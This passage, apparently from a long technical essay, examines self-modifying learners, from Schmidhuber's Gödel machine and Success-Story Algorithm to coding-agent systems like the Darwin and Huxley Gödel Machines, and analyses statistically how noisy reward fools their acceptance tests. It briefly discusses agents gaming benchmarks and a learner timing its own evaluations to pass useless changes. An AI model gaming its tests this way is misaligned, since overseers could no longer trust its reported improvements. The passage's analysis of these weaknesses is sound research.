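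The machine can add its observations to a proof as further theorems. But if an observation contradicts an axiom, the system becomes inconsistent, and in standard logic the machine can then prove anything, including that any given rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber notes that probabilistic axioms avoid some of these problems. Under an axiom that the lever produces a reward with a probability of 0.99, one failure isn't a contradiction. Observations are less likely to contradict weaker axioms, but weaker axioms allow fewer proofs.

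A second drawback is that the machine misses some improvements. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system of the usual kind that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must ignore some useful rewrites. In practice, it must also ignore those whose proofs take too much time or memory. Schmidhuber isn't worried by this because he thinks people couldn't do much with an unprovable improvement either.

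This is unconvincing, since people often try something without proof and see whether it works, as SSA does. A Gödel machine can experiment too, but it first has to prove that the experiment's expected benefit is greater than the loss. That proof again requires axioms that describe the environment well enough.

The search for proofs also takes time. The initial searcher uses a form of Levin search to try "proof techniques", which are programs that write proofs. If a technique has probability P, the search takes up to a constant multiple of 1/P times as long as the technique itself. For a technique of ten instructions, each chosen from 70 equally likely ones, 1/P is about 2.8 × 10¹⁸. A computer that executes a billion steps per second would need about 90 years for every step of the technique, even if the constant were 1. The machine may later find a faster searcher, but it has to use the initial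 one to prove that the first such improvement is worth making.

The design therefore depends on good initial axioms. Schmidhuber's 2005 conference paper, *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners*, ends with the practical question of which useful theorems to supply as axioms so that the machine needn't prove them from scratch. The 2006 edition of the original report ends with the same question. Neither paper contains an experiment.

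Schmidhuber calls his Gödel machine's way of learning "theoretically much more powerful" than SSA. He writes that SSA measures how useful past changes have been and doesn't necessarily encourage provably optimal ones. But he describes SSA as practical work and says that learners using it had solved a complex task in a large, partially observable environment. He also suggests that SSA and his other earlier methods could provide the Gödel machine's initial policy. Such a machine would learn from measured results until it found its first proof.

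## Later systems that judge self-changes by measured results

In a 2011 workshop abstract summarising earlier work, Schmidhuber called SSA "a very simple but general method waiting to be re-discovered". David Bossens and colleagues at the University of Southampton ran the most direct later trials, combining SSA with deep neural networks. Other researchers have since built programs that change themselves and judge the changes by measured results, but with different rules from SSA's.

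### SSA with a neural network

The machines of the 1990s could add and compare numbers, but they could recognise a pattern in their inputs only if they came across a long series of suitable instructions by chance. In *Learning to learn with active adaptive perception*, Bossens, Townsend and Sobey (2019) therefore gave such a machine a neural network and instructions for consulting and changing the network.

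The experiments used three kinds of network. The fixed network has two hidden layers of ten units each. One instruction runs it on the machine's current inputs and makes the move it selects, and another changes a weight. The growing network starts without hidden units, and the machine has instructions for adding units and connections. The deep recurrent Q-network (DRQN) has a memory and learns from stored experiences to estimate the value of each move, much as Q-learning does. The machine can hand control to the DRQN until a chosen event occurs or a time limit runs out. It also sets how often the DRQN moves at random.

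Bossens and colleagues made two changes to SSA. First, undoing a block restores the old state of the fixed or growing network as well as the old probabilities. They didn't do this for DRQN training because they considered each training step to include its own evaluation. But that evaluation measures how well the network's estimates fit stored experiences, not how fast reward comes in. SSA can't undo DRQN training that makes the learner's behaviour worse.

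Second, only moves count as taking time, not learning, calculating or undoing. This makes the results easier to compare with those of conventional learners, which usually ignore computing time, but it gives up a main feature of Schmidhuber's reward rate, which is that it counts computing time.

The tests use mazes of 13 by 13 fields. As in 1995, the learner senses only whether the four neighbouring fields are free. It receives a reward of 1 at the goal and then continues from its starting field or, in half of the experiments, from a random one. There are no restarts or time limits, so a learner may spend thousands of steps in a dead end. The shortest routes take 4 to 8 steps in the ten easy mazes, where a life lasts 5 million steps, and 11 to 30 steps in the ten difficult mazes, where a life lasts 80 million.

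The table shows approximate reward rates at the end of life, as a percentage of the best possible rate:

| Learner | Easy mazes | Difficult, fixed start | Difficult, random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine without a network | 30 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Machine with fixed network | 30 | 10 | 8 |
| Machine with growing network | 30 | 8 | 7 |
| Machine with DRQN | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| DRQN alone | 70 | 40 | 40 |

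In the difficult mazes, the old machine performed about four times as well with the fixed network, but DRQN alone was still far better. Combining the machine with a DRQN gave the highest lifetime averages in these mazes, 31% with a fixed start and 36% with a random one, but the advantage over DRQN alone was not statistically significant. In the easy mazes, the combination did worse than DRQN alone.

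The combined learner's main advantage was that it got stuck less often than DRQN alone. Early in its life, DRQN alone found nearly optimal routes in four of the ten difficult mazes but frequently got trapped in the others. While it wandered around a dead end, it filled its memory with useless experiences, so its training didn't help it escape. The combined learner used its network for 70 to 90% of its moves near the goal, but for only 20 to 60% in misleading corridors, where it relied more on its table of probabilities for a rough direction. The statistical evidence for this advantage is weak. Bossens and colleagues compared four learners with DRQN under two conditions, and four of the eight comparisons gave p-values just below 0.05, none of which would pass a standard correction for making eight comparisons.

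Counting only moves, and not computing time, also favoured DRQN. In the difficult mazes, DRQN alone collected reward four or five times as fast per move as the machine with the fixed network. But its runs took 40 to 50 days, at least 16 times as long as most runs of the other machine, which took 20 to 60 hours on a supercomputer. The machine with the fixed network therefore collected more reward per hour of computing, at least with these programs.

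Bossens and colleagues counted how many of the surviving changes the learner had made at each point in its life. The number rose over time, which they interpret as learning to learn, and peaked suddenly at the very end. They say the peak occurred because SSA had tested the newest changes only a few times. The same effect could explain some of the earlier rise, since SSA tests newer changes before it can reach older ones. The study doesn't include a machine that changes itself without SSA, so it can't show how much the test contributed.

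### A version for changing tasks

Bossens (2020) continued this work in his doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement learning with limited prior knowledge in long-term environments*, which studied learners that face a sequence of different tasks. Such learners often suffer from catastrophic forgetting, which means they lose their skill at one task while learning another. SSA can also cause this if the tasks give different amounts of reward.

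Suppose a learner receives 20 units of reward in its first 1,000 steps on task A, then makes a change that raises this to 100 units per 1,000 steps. After another 1,000 steps, it is switched to task B, where even the best policy earns only 10 units per 1,000 steps. After 8,000 steps on B, the learner has received 180 units in the 9,000 steps since its change, or 20 per 1,000 steps. This is no better than before the change, so SSA undoes it, even though the learner earned as much as possible on B, and the learner has to start again when A returns.

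Bossens's "Lifelong Success Story Algorithm" uses task-specific reward rates, which he calls velocities. He reports that correcting for the different reward functions helped avoid forgetting. To keep separate rates, the learner has to know which task each reward belongs to, whereas Schmidhuber's learner needed only a single running total.

The thesis also compares two deep reinforcement learning methods on the sequence of tasks. DRQN could learn and remember fewer tasks than proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts its policy more slowly. Bossens found that learners performed better with several policies, each specialising in some of the tasks. This suggests that a learner could also protect old skills by storing them separately, instead of deciding which changes to a single policy to keep.

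A small informal experiment, cybertronai's *ssa-bias-transfer-mazes*, makes the comparison that the 2019 study lacks. It uses a 5 by 5 maze with the goal in a different corner for each of four tasks. The learner adjusts its policy with a standard gradient method, and SSA can undo the adjustments. The strict test emptied the stack whenever the task changed, so the experiment lets SSA test a change only once it is at least 200 steps old.

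Over ten runs, the learner solved 83% of its late attempts with SSA and 70% without it, though on the third task SSA made it slightly worse, with 43% solved instead of 50%. A learner that started from scratch on each task solved all of its late attempts, so in this maze, what the first learner had kept from earlier tasks hurt its performance, and SSA only reduced the harm.

### More running time for better versions

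Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, returned to the idea of a neural network that rewrites its own weights. Schmidhuber's 1993 network could address only one weight at a time. In the new network, each layer changes its whole weight matrix W at every step. Besides its normal output, it produces a "key" k, a "query" q and a learning rate β. It then makes the change

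W ← W + σ(β) · (ψ(Wψ(q)) − ψ(Wψ(k))) ⊗ ψ(k).

The functions ψ and σ keep numbers within fixed limits. The expression in brackets is the difference between the matrix's response to the query and its response to the key. The symbol ⊗ multiplies every number in this difference by every number in ψ(k), so a few dozen numbers can change thousands of weights. The update moves the matrix's response to the key towards its response to the query.

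Instead of finding good starting weights by gradient descent, as in 1993, Kirsch and Schmidhuber start with random ones and use a procedure they call fitness monotonic execution:

1. Choose a stored version of the network at random, favouring versions with a higher average reward.
2. Run it for 1,000 steps, during which it changes itself.
3. Store the result as a new version and return to step 1.

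The procedure does not undo a bad change, but it gives the version containing that change little running time. To limit memory use, it sorts versions into 100 performance ranges and keeps the 100 most recent in each.

The first test was a bandit problem with two machines, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0. After about 40 rounds of self-modification and selection, the network always chose the right machine. A simple hill-climbing method, which adds random noise to the weights and keeps the best network, did equally well. In the second test, the network had to balance a pole on a moving cart. It learned faster than hill climbing and eventually kept the pole up for about 100 steps. Both results come from five runs.

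Kirsch and Schmidhuber suggest that their procedure selected better ways of making changes as well as better policies. This would explain the result with the pole, but a simpler explanation is that the network's formula produces changes of a particular form, which may suit the task better than random noise from the beginning. One could test between these explanations by checking whether late versions make more useful changes than early versions when both start from equally good policies.

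In a third test, the two bandit machines swapped payouts at random times. The network learned to switch to the better machine only when its inputs included the reward. In that case, it had therefore acquired a simple learning rule of its own.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber call SSA a related algorithm but criticise it for keeping only one history of changes, which makes it hard to spread the work over many processors and may slow down exploration. They don't test SSA on their tasks, and they describe their own experiments as minimal.

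### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Since 2024, most work on programs that change themselves has used coding agents. A coding agent consists of a language model and a program that gives the model instructions and tools, such as a file editor. Because this program is itself code, the agent can edit it.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents its system, DGM, as a practical relative of the Gödel machine that relies on test results instead of proofs. DGM starts with an archive containing one simple agent. In each round, it chooses a parent from the archive. The parent reads logs of its own test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code. DGM then tests the new agent on a coding benchmark.

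The new agent enters the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code. Its score doesn't affect admission, only how often DGM chooses it as a parent. The probability of being chosen is roughly proportional to the agent's score and inversely proportional to the number of its working children. This probability never falls to zero, so any archived agent may have children later.

DGM tests agents in stages because testing is expensive. On SWE-bench, where agents fix problems in existing Python projects, each agent first gets 10 tasks. If it shows it can edit code, it gets 50 more. It gets another 140 only if it has solved over 40% so far and is among the two best in the archive.

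After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of smaller tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model stayed the same, so the gains came from the code around it. For example, the agents learned to replace parts of a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts and choose the best.

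Many of these improvements carried over to a different language model or benchmark. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, while the first agent solved 19%. The best SWE-bench agent also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the first agent's score, although DGM had not used Polyglot in that run. The best Polyglot agent made a smaller gain on SWE-bench, solving 24.5% of the tasks compared with the first agent's 20%.

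Two ancestors of DGM's best SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. SSA could have undone the changes that produced them if it had been called while scores were down. DGM kept these changes, and later changes built on them led to the best agent.

Zhang and colleagues also ran DGM without the archive, so that each new agent came from the latest working one, and the results were worse. This shows that being able to return to earlier agents helps, but not that an archive is better than undoing changes. The version without an archive discarded agents only if they could no longer edit code. It kept changes that lowered the score, whereas SSA would have gone back to an earlier agent.

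In another comparison, the first agent made all the changes throughout the run. Progress soon slowed, which suggests that agents with better coding skills also make better changes. This comparison separates the benefit of improving the agent that makes the changes from the benefit of selecting good changes, which the 1990s experiments did not do. However, DGM's rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive stay fixed, like the undoing loop in SSA.

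### Scoring an agent by its descendants

DGM assumes that an agent with a higher score is also a better starting point for further changes. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, question this assumption. Schmidhuber is one of the authors of the paper, which first appeared in October 2025. Their system (HGM) judges an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. The clade's score is

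successes in the clade / (successes in the clade + failures in the clade).

Suppose agents X and Y have each attempted 20 tasks, and X has solved 10 while Y has solved 6. Each agent's descendants have attempted another 60 tasks in total, of which X's have solved 12 and Y's have solved 36. X's own score is higher, at 50% against 30%, but its clade has solved 22 of 80 tasks (27.5%), while Y's has solved 42 (52.5%). HGM is therefore more likely to choose Y as the next parent.

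HGM makes this choice by Thompson sampling. For each agent, it draws a random number from a probability distribution based on its clade's successes and failures, then chooses the agent with the highest number. The distribution is wide when the clade has few results, so the agent still has a chance of being chosen. Towards the end of the search, HGM narrows the distributions and concentrates on the clades that have done best.

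HGM also decides separately when to create an agent and when to test one. It creates a new agent whenever N^0.6 is at least as large as the number of existing agents, where N is the number of tests so far. This gives about 55 agents after 800 tests. HGM mainly tests agents that have scored well themselves, so it can stop testing a weak agent after a few failures. It chooses the final agent by that agent's own results, with an allowance for uncertainty.

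Wang and colleagues compared HGM with DGM and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA). According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), SICA promotes the agent with the best benchmark results, which then makes the next change. All three systems started with the same agent and had a limit of 800 tests:

| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Computing time | Polyglot | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
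| First agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | Did not finish | 25.4% | 572 hours |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 hours | 27.1% | 2,385 hours |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 hours | 30.5% | 347 hours |

The saving in computing time is large, but the differences in accuracy are small. On SWE-bench, the final agents solved 30, 32 and 34 of the 60 tasks, differences that could be due to chance. SICA had stopped making progress after 360 tests because of repeated errors.

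A better test of the main idea is whether clade scores predict the best result among an agent's descendants. Wang and colleagues left out the test results most closely tied to that best result, so that the same results wouldn't count in both the score and the outcome it was meant to predict. On SWE-bench, the correlation was 0.78 for HGM's measure, 0.44 for SICA's and 0.29 for DGM's. These figures give more weight to agents with more tests. If all agents count equally, HGM's lead over SICA on SWE-bench shrinks to 0.51 against 0.44, though on Polyglot it is much larger, at 0.87 against 0.27.

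In a longer run with 8,000 tests, HGM raised an agent's score on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the benchmark, from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tried the agent on 207 tasks from another version, unseen during the search. It solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the first agent and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading system designed by people. The gain over the first agent is about 11 tasks. The lead over SWE-agent is a single task, which supports the claim that HGM has matched human designers on this benchmark but not that it has overtaken them.

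Wang and colleagues also prove that a system with perfect knowledge of how promising each clade is could reproduce the decisions of a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests can be repeated under the same conditions, and that tests use no resources. These assumptions remove much of what made the problem hard for SSA's single-life learner. HGM can also only estimate each clade's promise, so the theorem explains why Wang and colleagues chose this measure but doesn't guarantee that HGM makes the right choices.

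### Successors in 2026

DGM and HGM usually have an agent work out what to change from one task it failed. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps HGM's method of choosing parents but gives the agent more to compare. The agent may receive its attempts at two different tasks, or another agent's attempt at the task it failed.

In their mathematical model, an agent solves a task only if all the components the task needs are correct. Suppose an agent fails a task that needs six components, one of which is faulty. A random guess at the fault has a one-in-six chance of being right. If the same fault also makes the agent fail a second task, and the two tasks share only two components, a guess between those two has a one-in-two chance. If the failures have different causes, the comparison points to the wrong components.

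With this system, a coding agent's score on Polyglot rose from 50.8% to 93.3%, again without a change to its language model. The improved agent reached 96.9% with a different model. These scores can't be compared directly with HGM's 30.5% because the agents used different models.

Other work extends what an agent can change. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a 2026 system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that changes one layer of its own neural network and confirms the change with a further run on 256 tasks. After the edit, it needed about 8% fewer tokens per attempt (tokens are the units of text a language model produces).

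*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) criticises DGM, HGM and similar systems because their results consist mainly of score gains at the end of a run. These gains don't show which changes were responsible, or whether an individual edit dealt with the failure that prompted it. The paper proposes randomised measurements of single edits instead. Working out which edits helped is the credit problem again, but it is easier to study in agents that can be copied and tested repeatedly.

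### How the rules differ

| System | What it measures | Over what period | Do later changes count towards earlier ones? | Can a rejected version return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSA | Reward per unit of time | From the tag before the change to the present | Yes | Only if the learner makes the same changes again |
| Fitness monotonic execution | Average reward per step | The version's running time | Only within the same run | Yes, while it remains in memory |
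| DGM | Share of coding tasks solved | A set of up to 200 tasks | No | Yes, if it can still edit code |
| HGM | Share of coding tasks solved by the agent and its descendants | All tests up to the present | Yes | Yes |

HGM is closest to SSA in crediting an early change for what later changes achieve. Schmidhuber helped to develop HGM, so it hardly counts as the rediscovery he predicted. Wang and colleagues describe SSA as earlier work on self-improvement, but they don't claim that HGM is based on it. The 2026 survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* places DGM and HGM in a line of work inspired by the Gödel machine.

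With SSA, a harmful change protected by later successes stays in the learner's only policy. HGM instead uses the clade's score only to decide which agent to modify next. A harmful edit can still pass from parent to child, but HGM keeps the agent from before the edit and can start a new branch from it.

The coding systems DGM and HGM can also test an old agent and a new one on the same tasks, so an outside change like the rise in parcel prices can't make the new one look better. But their scores cover only what the benchmark tests, and an agent may learn to game the benchmark. The scores also leave out the time spent learning. A run of DGM on SWE-bench takes about two weeks, which SSA would count, but this time doesn't lower any agent's score in DGM.

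These advantages depend on copies and restarts. The courier could keep all her old notebooks, as DGM keeps its old agents, but she couldn't test them under the same conditions.

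## How random reward misleads the test

SSA keeps a block of changes if the reward rate since they were made is higher than the rate before, however small the difference. When reward depends partly on chance, the two rates will almost always differ even if the policy stays the same, so SSA will sometimes keep changes because of luck rather than improvement.

### The error rate for one change

Suppose a learner receives a reward of 1 with probability 0.10 at every step. The first SSA call comes at step 1,000, the learner then makes a single change, and the second call comes at step 2,000. The change lowers the probability to 0.09.

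On average, the learner receives 100 rewards before the change and 90 after it. But each total typically varies by about 9, and the difference between the two has a standard deviation of about 13, which is larger than the expected loss of 10. The second total is higher about 21% of the time, and the harmful change then passes the test.

The table shows how often three changes pass the test when the learner has the same number of steps before and after each change. A tie counts as a failure.

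| Probability of reward after the change | Passes with 1,000 steps | Passes with 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 (harmful) | 21% | 0.8% |
| 0.10 (no effect) | 49% | 50% |
| 0.11 (helpful) | 76% | 99% |

Longer intervals help because the effect of a change on total reward grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the random variation grows only with the square root of that number. A change that has no effect has about a 50% chance of passing its first test, however long the interval is.

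SSA could require a clear lead, such as two standard deviations, which is 27 rewards in this example. With 1,000 steps, the harmful change would then pass only 0.2% of the time, but the helpful one would pass only 10%. SSA would also have to estimate how much the reward varies, though its tags record only the time and the total reward.

### Changes that do nothing

A learner makes many changes, so it also matters how many useless ones SSA leaves on the stack in the long run. Suppose that no change has any effect, SSA runs at equal intervals, the learner makes one block of changes in each interval, and undoing takes no time. The total reward is then a random walk, a sum to which each interval adds a random amount.

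Suppose the learner receives 1, 2 and 6 units of reward over three intervals, in some order. SSA doesn't test the first interval's block, so at most two tested blocks can survive the third call.

| Rewards in order | Rates between surviving tags | Tested blocks that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 6 | 1, 2, 6 | 2 |
| 1, 6, 2 | 1, 4 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 6 | 1.5, 6 | 1 |
| 2, 6, 1 | 2, 3.5 | 1 |
| 6, 1, 2 | 3 | 0 |
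| 6, 2, 1 | 3 | 0 |

If all six orders are equally likely, the average number of survivors is 5/6, or 1/2 + 1/3. Different rewards would change the results for individual orders, but not this average, as long as no two reward averages tie.

The general result follows because the surviving tags are corners of a lower hull, which mathematicians call the convex minorant of the random walk. After n calls, the number of tags on the stack, including the new one, equals the number of straight segments in the minorant. Erik Sparre Andersen discovered how this number behaves in the 1950s. *Concave Majorants of Random Walks and Related Poisson Processes* (Abramson and Pitman, 2010) states his theorem for the upper hull, and *Convex Minorants of Random Walks and Lévy Processes* (Abramson, Pitman and colleagues, 2011) gives the version for the lower hull.

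According to the theorem, the number of segments has the same probability distribution as the number of cycles in a random permutation. If n people each take a coat at random from a pile of their own coats, a cycle is a closed chain of people wearing one another's coats. Someone who gets their own coat is a cycle of one. The average number of cycles is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

The newest tag has no tested block after it yet, so we subtract 1 to count the useless blocks that have survived. This gives about 6.5 after 1,000 calls and 13.4 after a million. SSA therefore undoes more than 99% of the useless blocks, but the chance that no tested block is left after n calls is only 1/n, so after 1,000 calls a learner that has achieved nothing will have a success story 99.9% of the time.

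### Where the theorem's assumptions fail

The theorem assumes that the rewards in different intervals are exchangeable, meaning every order is equally likely. This assumption fails if a change affects reward or if the environment gets better or worse.

The formula also assumes that no two sets of intervals have the same average reward. Whole-number rewards violate this assumption by producing ties. Adding a tiny random variation to every reward would break all the ties without removing any corner of the hull, so with ties the formula gives an upper limit. In the extreme case, where every interval brings the same reward, SSA undoes every tested block.

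The formula also holds if each SSA call comes after a fixed number of equal rewards, so that the time between calls varies. Swapping the two axes of the graph turns the lower hull into an upper one, and Abramson and Pitman's version gives the same number of segments. But the formula no longer applies if the policy times a call according to its recent luck.

In Schmidhuber's writing task from the 1990s, 132 self-modification programs survived a million rounds. If none of them had affected reward, the formula suggests that roughly 13 would have survived. Useless changes and steady random reward can't explain so many survivors. But this doesn't mean that most of the 132 programs were useful, because a lasting rise in reward also protects useless changes made before or during it.

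### Credit for a return to average

Some useless changes survive because they happen to follow an unlucky spell. If the courier changes her route after a week with unusually few parcels, her earnings will probably rise the following week whether or not the new route is better. SSA counts this return to average in favor of the new route.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate for the learner with a reward probability of 0.10. Suppose it makes a change after its first 1,000 steps, and SSA tests the change after another 1,000. The chance of passing depends heavily on the first total:

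| Change | After 85 rewards | After 100 rewards | After 115 rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers the probability to 0.09 | 69% | 12% | 0.3% |
| Has no effect | 94% | 47% | 5% |
| Raises the probability to 0.11 | 99% | 83% | 29% |

A harmful change after a bad start is more than twice as likely to pass the test as a helpful one after a good start. A start of 85 rewards or fewer happens about 6% of the time.

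Later tests may not correct the mistake. If the first 1,000 steps bring 85 rewards, a change survives only while the average reward rate after it stays above 0.085. A useless change leaves the true rate at 0.10, so it becomes more likely to pass each test as the evidence accumulates. If SSA runs every 1,000 steps and no later change affects reward, the useless change has about a 93% chance of surviving forever. Even the harmful change, with a true rate of 0.09, has a 55% chance because its rate is also above 0.085.

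In their 1997 article, Schmidhuber and colleagues write that the success-story criterion can't justify any permanent change in irregular and random environments. This is true if "justify" means giving a good reason, but SSA may still keep unjustified changes permanently. Abramson and colleagues describe the convex minorant of a random walk that never ends. The average number of its segments that are j intervals long is 1/j times the chance that j intervals bring less reward than expected. That chance is usually about one half, so the average is about 1/(2j), and the sum over all lengths has no upper limit. If a learner made useless changes forever, the number that SSA never undoes would therefore also grow without limit, although very slowly.

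An unlucky spell matters most early in the learner's life. Later, SSA merges a short bad spell with the longer and more typical record before it, so the rate that the next change must beat hardly falls. The useless changes that survive are therefore mostly very old or very new. Abramson and colleagues prove a precise form of this for Brownian motion, the continuous limit of many random walks, where the corners of the minorant crowd together only at the beginning and the end.

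This pattern could also explain two experimental findings. In 1995, Schmidhuber noted that the oldest changes on the stack were very stable, but old changes would be stable even if they were useless. In 2019, Bossens and colleagues found that an unusually large number of the surviving changes came from the very end of the learner's life, which would also happen if the changes did nothing.

### Losing a good change

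Chance can also make SSA undo a helpful change. SSA tests the change again at every later call and keeps it only if the reward rate since the change is higher than the rate before it, so a single run of low rewards can be enough for SSA to undo it.

Suppose the learner receives exactly 100 rewards in its first 1,000 steps and then makes a change that raises the probability of reward to 0.11 per step. Later changes have no effect. If SSA runs every 1,000 steps, it undoes the helpful change at the first test about 17% of the time and at some point in the learner's life about 21% of the time. If SSA runs every 100 steps, these figures rise to 45% and about two thirds, because the first few tests are based on much less evidence.

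The test is therefore most likely to undo the good change early on. After a few thousand steps, the change has usually built up a lead that an ordinary run of low rewards can't erase.

If SSA wrongly keeps a change, a later test may still remove it. But once SSA undoes a good change, it collects no further evidence about that change, and the learner has to come across it again by chance. More frequent tests therefore remove harmful changes sooner but also lose more good ones, which the learner may have spent a long time finding.

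### Does SSA learn how long to wait?

Schmidhuber wrote in 2011 that SSA "automatically learns to extend self-evaluations until the collected reward statistics are reliable". This is partly true even without any learning, because at every call the reward rate since a surviving change covers a longer period, so random variation affects it less. But this helps only with changes that survive, and it doesn't correct an unlucky measurement from before the change, as the example with 85 rewards shows.

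The rest of the claim is about learning when to call SSA. In the first table, 21% of harmful changes pass the test, but under 1% pass when the learner waits ten times as long. A learner that waits longer therefore keeps fewer harmful changes, and its reward may rise further. SSA then gives some of the credit to the change that lengthened the wait, which is a reasonable way for the learner to become more patient.

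However, the learner may not end up with the right waiting time. A change that lengthens the wait may fail a noisy test before its benefits arrive, or survive just because it postpones the tests. A learner that waits longer also tries fewer changes.

A policy with access to its own reward might even learn to make the statistics less reliable. Suppose the learner received exactly 100 rewards in its first 1,000 steps and then made a useless change. The total reward since the change will drift around its expected value and eventually exceed it. If the learner calls SSA only at such a moment, the useless change will certainly pass its first test. Statisticians call this problem optional stopping. The countdown in the self-modifying machine of 1997 gave some protection against it.

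No published experiment with SSA tests the claim in isolation. The 1997 experiment with arithmetical functions used a fixed countdown of five rewards. If rewards arrive at random, a rate based on five of them has a standard error of about 45%. Five rewards are enough to detect a very large improvement, but distinguishing two rates that differ by 10% takes roughly 800 rewards on each side of the change. In the maze experiments with adaptive Levin search, the policy did not influence the schedule.

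The 1995 maze run with corrupted inputs doesn't test the claim either, since the noise affected what the machine sensed and not its reward. A direct test would run the same learner with several levels of random variation in reward and compare its waiting times. If the claim is right, the waiting times should get longer as the variation increases, and at each level the learner should do about as well as one with the best fixed waiting time for that level.

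### Tests with a stated error rate

When Schmidhuber developed SSA, other researchers were already using statistics to decide whether to keep a program's changes to itself. Greiner's *Learning Effective Performance Systems* describes one such method, PALO, which he first published in 1992 and presented in full in 1996. PALO improves a problem-solving program step by step, for example by changing the order in which the program applies its rules. It tries possible changes on a sample of problems and uses statistical tests to decide whether the changed program is really better.

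The user chooses two numbers, ε and δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, PALO's final program performs within ε of a local optimum, a program that none of the available changes would improve. Greiner's related 1992 method, PIB, monitors a running database program and finds a series of strategies that, with high probability, are each better than the last. This is close to what SSA's success story seems to show, but PIB also limits the chance of being wrong. The guarantee requires a stable distribution of problems that the method can sample.

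*High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), brought a similar guarantee to reinforcement learning. Their method works with a batch of recorded experience. The user chooses a minimum performance level and an error probability δ, and the probability that the method returns a policy that performs below that level is at most δ.

The guarantee weakens with repeated use. The original paper gave an error bound of 2δ for a series of k improvements, but *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected it to kδ. With a δ of 0.05, the bound reaches 100% after twenty improvements and guarantees nothing, though the real risk may be lower. A self-modifying learner faces the same problem, since it may test thousands of changes.

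*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) studies this problem in language-model agents that edit their own instructions. Many of these agents keep an edit if it raises their score on a small set of test problems. ZayxShawn compares this to a researcher who tests many hypotheses on the same data and reports the ones that seem to work. SSA has the advantage of using new reward for each test, but it also accepts any increase, however small.

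PACE replaces this rule with a series of bets. It gives the old and new versions the same problems and ignores those that both solve or both fail. It starts with an imaginary balance of 1 and bets half its balance on the new version at each remaining problem. The balance grows by half if only the new version solves the problem and falls by half if only the old one does. PACE accepts the edit when the balance reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins.

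If the new version is no better, the bets are fair or unfavourable. The stake then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, according to a theorem by the mathematician Jean Ville. This limit holds no matter when the agent stops, so waiting for a lucky moment can't push the chance above 5%. Statisticians call such tests anytime-valid.

In one experiment, ZayxShawn gave the agents random variation but no real improvement to find. With the usual rule, the agents accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72 to 100% of those edits failed to improve accuracy on a separate set of problems. With PACE, they accepted almost none. When the experiment included one large improvement, the agents using PACE accepted only that improvement in all five runs.

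PACE may miss smaller improvements. With bets of one half, the stake tends to grow only if the new version wins more than 63% of the problems on which the two versions differ. Suppose we could run the policies with reward probabilities of 0.10 and 0.11 side by side. The better one would win only about 53% of the steps on which just one of them receives a reward, so PACE would usually reject it. Even with the best bet size, the test would need around 11,000 steps from each policy on average.

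PACE's 5% limit also applies to each edit separately, so over a long run an agent may still accept many useless edits. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) limit the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement by dividing a total error budget among all the tests. With a budget of 5%, the first test may have an error probability of 0.05/(1 × 2), or 2.5%, the second 0.05/(2 × 3), or 0.83%, and the kth 0.05/(k(k + 1)). However many tests are run, these probabilities never add up to more than 5%.

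In one experiment, Wu and colleagues had a program choose among seven settings for a method of numerical integration. Under a simple rule, the program tried each new setting on eight tasks and adopted it if it did better than the old one. In 76.5% of 2,000 runs, the program made at least one change that was not an improvement. With the error budget, this never happened, and the final success rate was 77.7% instead of 75.8%, but the program needed about nine times as many comparisons. A plain 5% limit on each test did just as well here with less testing.

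As the allowed error shrinks, real improvements also become harder to accept. In a simulated task with a modest gain, a test with at most 512 observations found the gain 29% of the time at an error level of 5%, but less than 5% of the time at the level allowed for the tenth test. Wu and colleagues also prove that such a system will eventually stop accepting changes if the strength of evidence each test can collect is limited. SSA, by contrast, keeps accumulating useless changes for as long as it runs.

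The agent in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* uses less formal safeguards. It tests each edit to its neural network against the unedited version on the same household tasks with the same random seeds, and treats any difference of less than two standard errors as noise. It ran 13 such tests during the one session that led to a lasting edit. Thirteen independent tests of edits that have no effect would produce at least one apparent success about 26% of the time.

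The agent therefore has to confirm its chosen edit once on 256 tasks that it couldn't use earlier in the session. In another of its four sessions, an edit had seemed to raise the number of completed tasks, but the agent withdrew it after finding no improvement on the reserved tasks. The rule for keeping an edit is still fairly lenient, because although the problem it was meant to fix must clearly become less frequent, the share of completed tasks only has to avoid a clear fall. Small losses could add up over many sessions. Wu and colleagues mention that Feng and colleagues studied a similar decline in medical software in 2021 and called it "bio-creep".

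### What repeatable trials provide

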